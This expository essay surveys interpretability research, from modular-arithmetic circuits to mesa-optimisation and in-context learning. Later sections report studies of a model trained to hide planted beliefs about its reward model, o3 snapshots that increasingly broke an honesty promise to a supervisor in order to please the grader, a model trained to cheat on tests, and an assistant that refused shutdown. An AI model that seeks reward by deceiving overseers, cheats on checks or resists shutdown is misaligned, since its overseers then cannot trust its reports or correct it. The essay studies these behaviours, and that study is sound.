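To test their account, they intervened on 128 networks. If the account is right, reversing the sign of the inputs from both shuffles should do no harm, because values that cancelled before still cancel, while reversing only one should ruin the cancellation. Accuracy stayed at 100% in the first case and fell to 0% in the second. They also replaced the neurons' usual activation function with the absolute value, which lets one neuron do the work of two. The loss dropped from about 2 millionths to less than 1 trillionth, an improvement the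 matrix account gave no reason to expect.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argued that both accounts described individual neurons correctly but failed to explain how they combine. Chughtai and colleagues had treated the neurons' multiplication as a black box. Stander and colleagues had identified when a neuron's inputs cancel, but many choices of values would cancel in the same cases, and some would produce a bad network. They had also left out the constants the last layer adds to the scores.

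Wu and colleagues found a structure that accounts for both sets of observations. In the most common S5 circuit, the structure is five evenly spaced arrows in a four-dimensional space. Every shuffle moves the arrows onto one another, just as it moves the cards. The circuit needs at least 25 neurons, one for each ordered pair of arrows, and every neuron measures its arrows against the same reference direction. The neurons' contributions add up to a score for each candidate that depends only on how the candidate differs from the correct answer. The structure also explains why Chughtai and colleagues had seen networks learn one four-dimensional family of matrices much more often than another of the same size. The less common family requires at least ten arrows, and therefore at least 100 neurons.

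They tested their account by using it to prove how accurate a network is. The simplest proof runs all 14,400 pairs of shuffles and counts the correct answers, which requires no understanding. An explanation is worth something if it allows a shorter proof. Wu and colleagues' program works in three steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly, and find the margin by which the correct answer beats the others. In the idealised network this margin is the same for every pair, so a single run is enough.
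2. Calculate how far the real network's scores could be from the idealised ones.
3. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than this possible error. On those pairs the real network must be right.

A false explanation cannot make the guarantee too high, because the program measures the idealised network's error instead of assuming the explanation is true. For 100 networks trained on S5, the arrow account gave a guarantee close to 100% for about half and 0% for the rest. Computing the guarantee took about a third as long as checking every pair. The coset account gave 0% for every network. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks that had failed and found that many did differ from their explanation. In some, the reference direction changed from neuron to neuron, and in others some pairs of arrows had no neuron.

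They then repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network where they knew the coset account could not hold. The results went in the same direction as before. So although the interventions could have refuted the coset account, passing them was only weak evidence for it. A high guarantee from a proof is strong evidence for an explanation, but a guarantee of 0% may only mean that someone translated a good explanation into a clumsy proof. Wu and colleagues allow that they may have done this to the coset account.

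### Different algorithms or different descriptions

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued that the earlier studies of modular addition had mistaken differences of detail for different algorithms. They proposed that the networks share an algorithm based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. On a 12-hour dial, for instance, 8 is the only hour that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 0 when divided by 4. A network could work out these two remainders separately and find the hour that fits both.

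A prime modulus such as 59 has no factors to divide by, so McCracken and colleagues loosen the idea. Each neuron responds to numbers that lie near one another when someone arranges them around a circle in steps of a certain size. One such neuron leaves many candidates, but neurons with different step sizes leave different ones, and only the correct answer fits them all. If every neuron follows a single wave, a theorem gives the number of frequencies that a network needs. With n as the modulus, m randomly chosen frequencies are enough when

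m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

where ρ is the required probability of success and δ is the required margin, as a share of the correct answer's score. For a 90% chance of a margin of one tenth, a modulus of 59 needs five frequencies, and a modulus a hundred times larger needs only nine. When the researchers trained clocks, pizzas and simpler networks on many moduli, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

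McCracken and colleagues compare clocks and pizzas to two programs that run the same search procedure but store their lists differently. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. After comparing hundreds of circuits, they conclude that networks with free attention and networks with fixed attention do not have distinct circuits, because whole groups of neurons form equivalent shapes in both.

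Whether two networks use "the same algorithm" depends partly on how much detail we count as part of the algorithm. The clock and pizza algorithms both fit the common template, since each combines rough clues from several frequencies. But we need more than the template to predict which input pairs a network will get wrong after we remove all but one circle, and the pizza description includes the detail that lets us do this.

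Researchers can also miss a simple algorithm because they describe the network in the wrong terms. Networks that learn modular multiplication seemed to need every frequency at once, which suggested a much messier algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to analyzing the numbers in their usual order. With modulus 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Multiplying 2 by 6 then means adding the exponents of 3² and 3³, which gives 3⁵, or 5 after wrapping around. When the numbers are listed by exponent, the analysis shows that the networks use only a few frequencies and multiply by adding exponents. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also supports the trigonometric explanation in a very different architecture. It reports the same identities in an image generator that works with pictures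 of numbers, in the simple case where each number has only one picture.

Accounts of arithmetic in large language models differ in similar ways. In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues described a collection of rules of thumb, each covering some of the problems. In 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark reported that language models add with a trigonometric method like the clock. These accounts may be closer than they sound. A component that responds whenever a sum ends in 5 follows a rule of thumb, but it is also periodic, since it responds to every tenth sum. Also in 2025, Lindsey and colleagues found that a model added using parallel paths, while the model's own explanation described the method taught at school, with a carried digit. This post hoc explanation is plausible, and the school method would give the right answers, but the explanation does not match the steps the researchers found.

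### Proofs that explanations are not unique

So far, each dispute might have ended with one winner after enough work. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) asked whether there has to be one. The researchers trained networks on functions of true and false values and kept the networks so small that a computer could list every candidate explanation. More than one candidate passed in every case, and in four different ways:

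- Several circuits can reproduce the network's behaviour. If a network has two copies of a neuron and needs only one, a circuit with either copy will do.
- One circuit can have several interpretations. A neuron that is 1 only when both of its inputs are 1 computes "and". If 0 stands for true, the same neuron computes "or".
- Several algorithms can match the network's causes and effects under interchange interventions.
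- One algorithm can match in several places, such as either of the two copied neurons.

Some of these differences matter little to most people, such as which of two identical neurons an explanation mentions. But two algorithms with different steps would lead them to expect different behavior from a modified network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* discusses the pragmatic option of accepting any explanation that helps people predict or control the network, even if it isn't unique. The difficulty, as the disputes over S5 suggest, is that an explanation can predict the effects of one set of interventions and still fail on the next.

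*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports a more troubling result. Suppose a researcher doing an interchange intervention may use any mathematical translation between a layer's numbers and the values in the explanation, however complicated. Then, under mild conditions, the researcher can match any algorithm perfectly with any network.

The two-bit network shows how this can happen. Story B, with its detectors of "a without b" and "b without a", failed the swaps because h1 and h2 are both 0 on (0, 1) and on (1, 0). Now include the idle neuron h3, which the output ignores. Each input then produces a different set of numbers, so a translation can recover story B's values:

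| Input (a, b) | h1, h2, h3 | "a without b" | "b without a" | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If we copy "a without b" from (1, 0) into a run on (1, 1), we get the values 1, 0 and remainder 1, which never occur together in an ordinary run. Story B predicts 0 for this combination, and nothing fixes its translation, so we can assign it to any unused state for which the network outputs 0, such as h1 = 0, h2 = 0 and h3 = 2. If we treat every other new combination the same way, story B passes all its swaps. It passes because of the translation we chose, since the network is unchanged and its output still doesn't depend on the neuron that distinguishes (1, 0) from (0, 1).

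The theorem assumes that different inputs still produce different numbers at every layer, which adding h3 ensured. This assumption fails for the original two neurons, so story B cannot be made to fit them. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* also tested the problem in practice on two standard tasks, judging whether items in pairs are equal and identifying which person a sentence refers to. Even networks with random weights matched the proposed algorithms almost perfectly. The learned translations also worked on inputs not used to train them, so they had not simply memorised the examples.

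One reply is to restrict the translations. Many researchers believe that networks represent features as straight directions in a layer, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* suggests allowing only linear translations when there is reason to believe the features in question are represented this way. Under a strict version of the rule, a value must lie along one direction, and a swap must leave everything at right angles to it unchanged. Story B fails this test because the only direction that separates "a without b" from the other cases is h3 itself, and changing h3 has no effect on the output. But if a network does not store its features in straight lines, the same rule could reject a correct explanation. Researchers would then have to weigh how well a translation fits against how complicated it is, and there is no agreed way to do that.

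### Networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights is a useful control because any story about what it learned must be false. If a method produces equally good explanations for trained and random networks, its good results for trained networks are not evidence of learned structure.

One common method for interpreting language models uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's numbers as a short list of active features. A language model can then describe each feature, and an automatic score measures how well the description predicts when the feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that such scores do not separate trained networks from random ones. The descriptions of a random network may be accurate, because random weights still turn different texts into different numbers.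 A feature could respond mainly to legal terms, for example, without the network having learned anything about law. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies a similar control to the autoencoders themselves, comparing them with random baselines.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a statistical test. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study in which careless statistics made a dead fish appear to have brain activity. A researcher first chooses a number that measures how well an explanation fits. The researcher then randomises the network many times, applies the same method to each random version, and counts how many of the resulting explanations fit at least as well as the original. The p-value is this count plus one, divided by the number of random versions plus one. If the explanations for 4 of 99 random networks fit at least as well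 as the original, p is 5/100, or 0.05.

The researcher also has to decide what to randomise. Replacing all the weights with random values tests whether the explanation depends on training at all. Training on shuffled labels produces a network that has learned something, but not the task, and a partly trained version of the original network is an even closer comparison. An explanation might easily fit the trained network better than it fits the one with random weights, but no better than it fits the other two.

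An explanation can also be wrong even if it fits a trained network much better than it fits random ones. The clock formula accounts for about 75% of the variance in a pizza network's scores, far more than we would expect in a network with random weights, so it would pass this test despite describing the wrong algorithm. To reject it, researchers needed a specific rival explanation and an experiment for which the two predicted different results, such as keeping only one circle and adding numbers from opposite sides of it.

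## The training objective in the explanation

People often explain a network by its objective, saying that it "tries to minimise its loss", even though networks with the same loss can use different algorithms, as the clock and pizza networks did. The phrase could describe the network's history, meaning that training changed the weights in ways that lowered the loss. It could describe behaviour, meaning that the outputs are what we would expect from something pursuing a low loss, even on inputs unlike the training data. Or it could describe mechanism, meaning that the network represents and evaluates the loss while it runs, and uses the result to produce its output.

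A training log is enough to confirm how the network was trained. Testing a claim about its behaviour requires new inputs, preferably ones where the output that gives a low loss differs from the output that serves some rival aim. Testing a claim about its mechanism requires examining the network's internal computations.

### A loss without a label

For an ordinary classifier, the claim about mechanism is false. The usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. If the cat-and-dog classifier outputs 0.8 for "cat", the loss is −ln 0.8, or 0.22, when the label is "cat", and −ln 0.2, or 1.61, when the label is "dog". People who use the classifier give it a picture without a label, so nothing in the running program determines which loss is right. Even during training, the label goes to the program that adjusts the weights, not to the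 network.

At most, a network could estimate its loss by weighting the loss for each possible label by the probability it assigns to that label: 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61 = 0.50. But this estimate is zero when the output is 0 or 1, so a classifier that minimized it would always be completely certain, and one that outputs 0.8 is not minimizing it.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish what a system is optimised for from what it optimises for. They call a system an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a person searched for a shape that would, but the cap does no searching. Similarly, training optimises image classifiers for low error, but the classifiers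 generally do no optimisation themselves.

Hubinger and colleagues also define a system's "behavioural objective" as the objective that its behaviour appears to optimise. Every object has one, since we can always say that a bottle cap perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Attributing a behavioural objective to a system is therefore only useful if it predicts behaviour that we didn't use to identify the objective.

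### Networks that search

A trained network can itself be an optimiser. If it runs its own search, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimiser and the objective of that search the mesa-objective, which can differ from the training objective. They imagine an agent rewarded during training for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" score equally well in every training maze, and only a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors would show which one the agent pursues. Hubinger and colleagues point out that once training is over, the agent's actions no longer depend on the reward that shaped it. Their other example is evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who may decide not to have children, though they warn that this analogy would not hold up under intense scrutiny.

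They give a simple model of when training should produce a network that searches. Let P be the total optimisation that training can do, N the number of different situations that each need their own behaviour, x the amount of searching the network does in a situation, and f(x) what it costs training to build that ability. Training then favours the x that maximises

(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose that P is 100 and each unit of search ability takes 10. With two situations, using all of P for ready-made rules gives each situation 50 units, while using it all for search gives each 10. With a hundred situations, the rules give each 1 unit and search still gives 10. The two options are equal at ten situations, and search does better above that. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes questionable simplifications. It also omits a difficulty they discuss elsewhere, which is that training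 improves a network in small steps and a partly built search algorithm may be no more useful than none.

A network could therefore have an internal objective, which need not be the one used in training. In 2019 there was little evidence that any network had learned such an objective without being built to. Hubinger and colleagues thought it would be hard to tell whether one had, because networks were difficult to interpret and nobody had a precise general definition of an optimiser.

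### Reward as a multiplier

Much of the later argument was about reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and is adjusted so that rewarded actions become more likely. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argued against inferring that a well-trained agent wants reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably makes choices such as taking reward without pizza over pizza without reward. An agent can meet this definition without representing reward anywhere, so calling an agent a reward optimizer is a claim about its behaviour.

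He doubts that agents will turn out this way because reward acts on an agent by changing its weights. For example, an agent with one weight w might go right with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). If w starts at 0, p is 0.5. Suppose the agent goes right and gets a reward of 10. REINFORCE, a basic training algorithm, then increases w by the step size times the reward times (1 − p). With a step size of 0.1, the increase is 0.5, which raises p to 0.62. A reward of 5 with a step size of 0.2 would have produced the same agent. The reward scaled the update, and the agent doesn't contain the reward's value.

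This shows that an agent can be good at getting reward without representing it, but not that every agent works this way. In a note added in 2023, Turner limited the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, the family that includes REINFORCE. Some other agents plan using predicted reward. MuZero, for example, searches through possible moves with a learned model that predicts their rewards, so it evaluates predicted reward while it runs. According to a forum question, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern objected to Turner on this point, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The questioner asked for proofs or experiments showing which ones.

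Part of the disagreement is over words, because the training algorithm can be maximising reward when the agent it produces is not. The distinction is clearest when training stops before anyone uses the agent. *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* distinguishes the states an agent acts to bring about from the measure of success that shapes it, and notes that only the acting continues after training ends. People go on learning, so they act and are shaped at the same time. An artificial agent that kept updating its weights in use would also have its reward computed in the running system, though possibly in a part that does not affect the next action.

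### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the best-known experiment on the claim about behaviour. The researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a simple platform game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and looks for a coin. The agents received a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agents still got past obstacles competently, but they often missed the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

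The reward had been correct, and training had raised it. The prediction that the agents would go for coins failed because the coin had always been at the end of the training levels. The failures became rarer as the researchers placed the coin randomly in more of those levels. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of the training levels was enough for agents to find coins anywhere in a level.

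These were also tests of behaviour, so they don't justify replacing one design story with another in which the agent's real goal was the end of the level. An agent that moved right whenever the way was clear would have behaved the same. Separating the two descriptions would take a level that runs from right to left. *CoinRun* (2023) gives another reason for caution about scores. A standard agent did 3.63% better than expected in one comparison, which might suggest some interest in coins but could equally have come from avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck. The same work reports that a different agent learned to go for the coin after more practice in levels with moved coins, although it got no reward information there.

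### Gradient descent inside a forward pass

The CoinRun agents were small, and the point about them didn't require looking inside them. Researchers have made a much stronger claim about mechanism for transformers. A language model can often do a task on a new input when the prompt contains a few examples, even though its weights stay the same. This is called in-context learning. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that, while processing the prompt, the transformer runs gradient descent, the procedure that trains networks, on a small internal model.

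With one number per input, the arithmetic fits in a few lines. The prompt holds two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the query 3. The small model predicts w·x, and w starts at 0. Its loss is the squared error averaged over the examples and halved:

L(w) = ¼[(w − 2)² + (2w − 4)²].

At w = 0 the loss is 5 and the slope is ½[(0 − 2)·1 + (0 − 4)·2] = −5. One step at a learning rate of 0.4 moves w to 2, so the prediction for the query is 2 × 3 = 6.

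A linear attention layer (attention without the usual step that turns matches into proportions) reaches the same answer by a different calculation. For each example, it multiplies the example's input by the query and by the example's output. It then adds the products, which gives 1·3·2 + 2·3·4 = 30. The layer's weights multiply this sum by 0.2 (the rate divided by the number of examples) to give 6.

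The layer never computes the 5, or any other value of the loss. Its arithmetic also fits objectives other than squared error. For example, the small model could instead aim to make its predictions agree in sign and size with the outputs, by raising the average of y·w·x. At w = 0 the slope of this objective is also 5 in the upward direction, and one step at the same rate again gives 6. We could also describe the arithmetic without an objective: each example adds its own output to the prediction, with more weight the larger the product of its input and the query. For a single layer starting from zero, all three descriptions give the same output on every prompt, so "gradient descent" is another way to describe the arithmetic.

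It becomes misleading if someone takes it to mean that the layer acts *in order to* lower the loss. If we double the numbers in the examples to (2, 4) and (4, 8) and keep the query at 3, the correct answer is still 6, but the layer outputs 0.2 × (2·3·4 + 4·3·8) = 24. This corresponds to w = 8, which raises the loss from 20 to 180. A system that checked its loss would have taken a smaller step. Von Oswald and colleagues found that trained layers also got much worse on inputs from a wider range than in training, as did real gradient descent with its rate fixed in advance.

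The gradient-descent description becomes more informative when the network has two layers. Suppose each layer takes a step at a rate of 0.2 on the original examples. The first layer predicts 3 and replaces the outputs stored with the examples, 2 and 4, with the remaining errors, 1 and 2. The second layer applies the same sum of products to these errors and adds 1.5, for a total of 4.5, which matches two steps of gradient descent on the squared error. If the second layer used the original outputs again, the total would be 6. Although the loss itself is still absent from the computation, the description now implies that the network computes errors and stores them in a particular place, which a researcher could check by swapping the stored values between runs.

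Von Oswald and colleagues also tested whether training produces such a layer. They trained a linear attention layer on randomly generated problems, each with ten examples whose inputs were ten numbers long, and compared it with a layer whose weights they had set by hand to perform a gradient step. On 10,000 new problems, the two made almost the same predictions. After a correction for scale, the trained weights matched the constructed ones, and a layer with the average of both sets of weights did just as well. These results are strong evidence that the trained layer computes a gradient step.

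The match weakened as the networks became more like real transformers. Networks with several layers beat plain gradient descent, so von Oswald and colleagues compared them with a variant that also transforms the inputs at every step. With five layers, this variant had ten extra numbers to tune, and averaging the trained and constructed weights now raised the loss. The match was also weaker for standard attention than for linear attention. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only a limited part of a complex process. They also call the trained transformers mesa-optimisers, but the definition by Hubinger and colleagues requires an explicitly represented objective, which the single-layer network lacks.

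Other researchers describe the same kind of network with other algorithms. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) proposes a form of gradient descent that rescales its steps by different amounts in different directions. It also cautions that outside linear problems it is hard to define "learning gradient descent" mathematically. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers use a second-order method, which takes account of how sharply the loss curves. In the example with one weight, such a method divides the slope by the average squared input. For (1, 2) and (2, 4), this gives 5/2.5 = 2 and a prediction of 6, as before. For the doubled examples, it gives 20/10 = 2 and the right answer, 6, instead of 24. People who disagree about which algorithm a given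 network uses can therefore settle the matter by testing it with prompts on an unusual scale.

### Pretrained language models

These networks were trained on regression problems. Whether a language model trained on ordinary text does anything similar is a separate question. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, criticize researchers for blurring the two. Showing that some weights make a transformer perform gradient descent on some task does not show that the weights of a real language model do.

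Their first arguments concern the weights. At the size of LLaMA, a language model from Meta, the construction by von Oswald and colleagues would have zeros in more than 99.99% of the entries in two of the layer's matrices, but LLaMA's matrices have far fewer entries near zero. The construction also has the number of examples built into its weights, while people give language models prompts with any number of examples or none. Finally, the weights of another model, GPT-J, kept changing during a stretch of training in which its in-context learning hardly changed, so in-context learning can't require one precise setting of the weights.

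Their second argument is that language models are sensitive to the order of the examples in a prompt, whereas gradient descent on a batch is not, because it averages over the examples. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight examples from a news classification task in ten different orders. Its output probabilities varied more than when they trained the model on the same examples with gradient descent, and more even than with two training methods for which order does matter.

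Shen and colleagues also compared the outputs directly. One copy of LLaMA-7B got up to eight examples in its prompt, while another was trained on those examples and got none in its prompt. On four text tasks, the two copies ranked likely next words differently, and the prompted one usually did better. The trained copy was right 36 to 49% of the time with eight examples, depending on the task, and needed 512 to reach 65 to 75%. The researchers suspect that a prompted model often recognises a task it can already do, so it doesn't have to learn the task from the examples.

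Some of these objections have replies. The count of zeros is weak evidence, because von Oswald and colleagues had already noted that only certain products of the matrices need to match their construction, and two matrices with no zeros can have a product with many. Training all of LLaMA on the examples is also a poor test of the original proposal, in which the transformer updates a small model inside itself. Shen and colleagues also trained one matrix in a middle or late layer, where earlier work suggested the small model might be, and still found a gap. But they could not search every possible place, and they accept that the universal equivalence they tested may be too strong a hypothesis. They conclude that the question is open. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) has since extended the theory, proposing that transformers with standard attention may learn to classify by a kernel version of gradient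 descent.

Even if a language model did run gradient descent on its prompt, it would be minimizing a different objective from the one it was trained on. The loss inside the model would measure errors on the examples in the prompt, whereas the training loss measured errors in predicting text.

### Plans inside a puzzle-solving agent

Some researchers have looked for goals inside networks and found related structure that the networks demonstrably use. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning helps. The agent had no built-in planner or model of the game's rules. Its three layers each ran three rounds of computation before every move.

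Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They trained small linear probes on the agent's internal numbers to predict, for every square of the grid, from which direction the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes that saw only the board.

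When the researchers drew the results as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some examples, a route ran into an obstacle and the agent replaced it with a longer one or sent the box to another target. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five moves, its routes improved over the 15 extra rounds of computation.

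Probes can find information that a network doesn't use, so Bush and colleagues also changed the agent's plans. They built levels with a short and a long route, either for the agent or for a box. Without intervention, the agent used the short route. They then added the probe's direction for "never" to the agent's internal numbers at squares on the short route, and the direction for the long route's first move at the square where that route starts. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random directions of similar size.

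| Route changed | Direction added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | From probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | From probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random directions worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely from one set to another, so the clearest result is for boxes in layer 3. The plans also developed alongside the behaviour they were meant to explain. At points in training where the probes could read the routes well, the agent solved more levels when it had extra time before moving.

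It is therefore fair to describe this agent's mechanism as planning routes for boxes. But the probes detect moves, not scores. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans comes mainly from examples in which it abandons a poor route, and these do not show that it represents reward or calculates how much reward a route would bring. The claim that it pushes boxes to targets by planning is better supported than the claim that it plans in order to maximise its reward, though both fit how well it plays. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in one other architecture and one other game, and leave open how general the result is.

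### Models that represent how they are scored

Training for modern language models often includes a reward model, a separate network that scores their answers. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), Marks and colleagues trained a language model in 2025 to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer. One was that reward models rate recipes more highly if they include chocolate, even where chocolate is completely inappropriate. Another was that reward models penalise a feature of the programming language Kotlin. Further training taught the model to hide these beliefs, and researchers then tried to uncover them.

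*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that models treated this way generalised to behave as the supposed preferences would suggest. *Diff Mining* describes a later attempt to recover the beliefs by comparing how the model and a reference version weight possible next words. "Kotlin", "chocolate" and "AI" were among the words that stood out, and "AI" pointed to the common theme. These words reveal what the extra training was about, but they don't locate any step at which the model estimates a score.

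The case shows that a network can represent an objective that guides its outputs. The beliefs in this case were false, so the represented objective can be far from the real one. The researchers put those beliefs there on purpose, so the case is little evidence of how often ordinary training has such an effect.

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for the effect in models not built to show it. They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. They agree with Turner that a model can earn high reward without representing reward. A reward-seeking model and one that does what its developers intend will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

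To change the beliefs, the researchers train one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader prefers one way of writing a program and users prefer another. A second copy gets documents with the preferences reversed. The researchers then give both copies programming tasks and compare how often each writes in the first way. If the grader's preference influences the model more than the users' preference does, the first copy will write that way more often. Documents about the grader's preferences alone would not work, because a model that writes to please users might infer that users share those preferences. The researchers tested the method on versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified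 whom each version had been trained to please.

They applied it to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, and could finish the work only by breaking that promise. An early snapshot broke it 40% of the time after reading that the grader rewards finishing tasks and the leadership prefers honesty, and 24% of the time after reading the reverse. For a late snapshot, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. Gaps in programming style also tended to grow. In a version of gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to cheat on tests for reward, the average shift towards the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

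The researchers tested for causation by altering a belief and observing what changed. Their experiments measure outputs, however, and do not show where the belief is stored. They also cover a narrow range of programming tasks, and Højmark and colleagues cannot rule out that some unnoticed difference between the documents favoured the grader. Both sets of documents made the early snapshot much more honest, probably because honesty was a topic in all of them.

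Højmark and colleagues cite reports by Anthropic as evidence from inside models. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including cases where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, probes could distinguish environments that were easy to cheat in from ones that were not, increasingly clearly as training went on. When Anthropic's researchers shifted the model's internal activity away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it received less reward in training. A probe alone would show much less than this intervention. For example, *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) describes linear probes that recover scores from late layers with an R² above 0.85, but those scores were written next to examples in the prompt, so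 the models had received them as input.

So some language models represent something about how they are scored and act on it. This representation is a belief about the grader, and it can be wrong. If the real grader for o3 had rewarded honesty, the late snapshot that had read the opposite would have kept breaking its promise and lost reward.

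## The training data in the explanation

When people say that a network does something because of its training data, they are usually making a claim about the past. They mean that the network would behave differently if its developers had left out certain examples, which can be true even if those examples only made small changes to many weights. But people often mean something stronger. They may mean that the text of the examples is still in the weights and could be extracted, or that the network has learned the process that produced the data, such as the law of gravity behind a list of planetary positions. Only these stronger claims describe the final system, and they need different evidence.

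### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how one of a network's outputs would change if a training example counted slightly more during training. The formula that Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, use can be written as

I(z) = −∇f(w)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, w).

- w stands for the weights at the end of training.
- z is the training example, and L(z, w) is the loss on it.
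- f(w) is the output that someone wants to explain, such as the probability of a particular answer.
- ∇ is the gradient, a list of how fast a quantity changes with each weight. The ᵀ means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products.
- H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that gives the curvature of the average loss over all the data. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the example's pull on the weights into the distance they would move before the other examples held them back.

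Multiplying I(z) by −1/N gives the estimated effect of removing z from a set of N examples.

The one-weight network that multiplies its input by w can illustrate this. Take ten training examples, all with input 1. Nine have target 2 and one has target 12. The squared error is lowest at the average target, so training ends at w = 3, and the output for an input of 5 is 15. To estimate how much of that output is due to the odd example, we need three numbers. The output changes by 5 for each unit of w, the second derivative of the average loss is 2, and the slope of the loss on the odd example is 2(3 − 12) = −18. This gives I = −5 × ½ × (−18) = 45, so removing the example should lower the output by 45/10 = 4.5, to 10.5. Retraining on the other nine examples gives w = 2 and an output of 10. The estimate is slightly off because the formula is a linear approximation at the current weights, and removing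 a tenth of the data is a large change.

Now suppose all ten targets had been 3. Training would again end at w = 3, but the slope of the loss on every example would be zero, so no example would have any influence. The running network is the same in both cases, so nobody could calculate an example's influence from it without the loss and the data.

The formula also assumes that training reached a single best setting of the weights. Developers of large networks usually stop training before reaching one, and many settings may do equally well. Grosse and colleagues therefore interpret the result as describing how the finished network would change if someone fitted it slightly more closely to z while keeping its weights and its other outputs near their present values. They expect this to miss larger effects that an example can have during training, such as helping a circuit to form.

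They applied the method to language models with up to 52 billion weights. In one output they studied, an AI assistant refused to be shut down and said it would prefer to continue existing. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential training passages shared little with the refusal except a few words. One was about a coalition government that had "no right to continue existing". For the largest model, the top passage was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal talks to its crew during a countdown.

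Grosse and colleagues found that influence was generally spread over many passages, and they could search only a fraction of the training text. The calculation also left out the assistant's further training. For these reasons, the findings don't establish that the assistant refused because of Hal.

Because descriptions of similar behaviour had the most influence on role-playing, they also suggest that it comes from imitation rather than sophisticated planning. The scores are weak evidence for this claim about mechanism. The networks that learned modular addition were trained only on solved sums, yet some learned the clock algorithm and others the pizza algorithm. A list of the most influential sums would not describe either algorithm.

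### How accurate attribution is

Researchers check influence scores by retraining the model without each of many random subsets of the data. They then compare the real changes in loss with the changes they predicted by adding up the scores. The usual measure, the linear datamodeling score, is 1 if the predictions put the subsets in the right order and about 0 if they are no better than chance.

Results for large language models were poor until recently. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed badly in most settings, partly because a model's weights can change without its behaviour changing.

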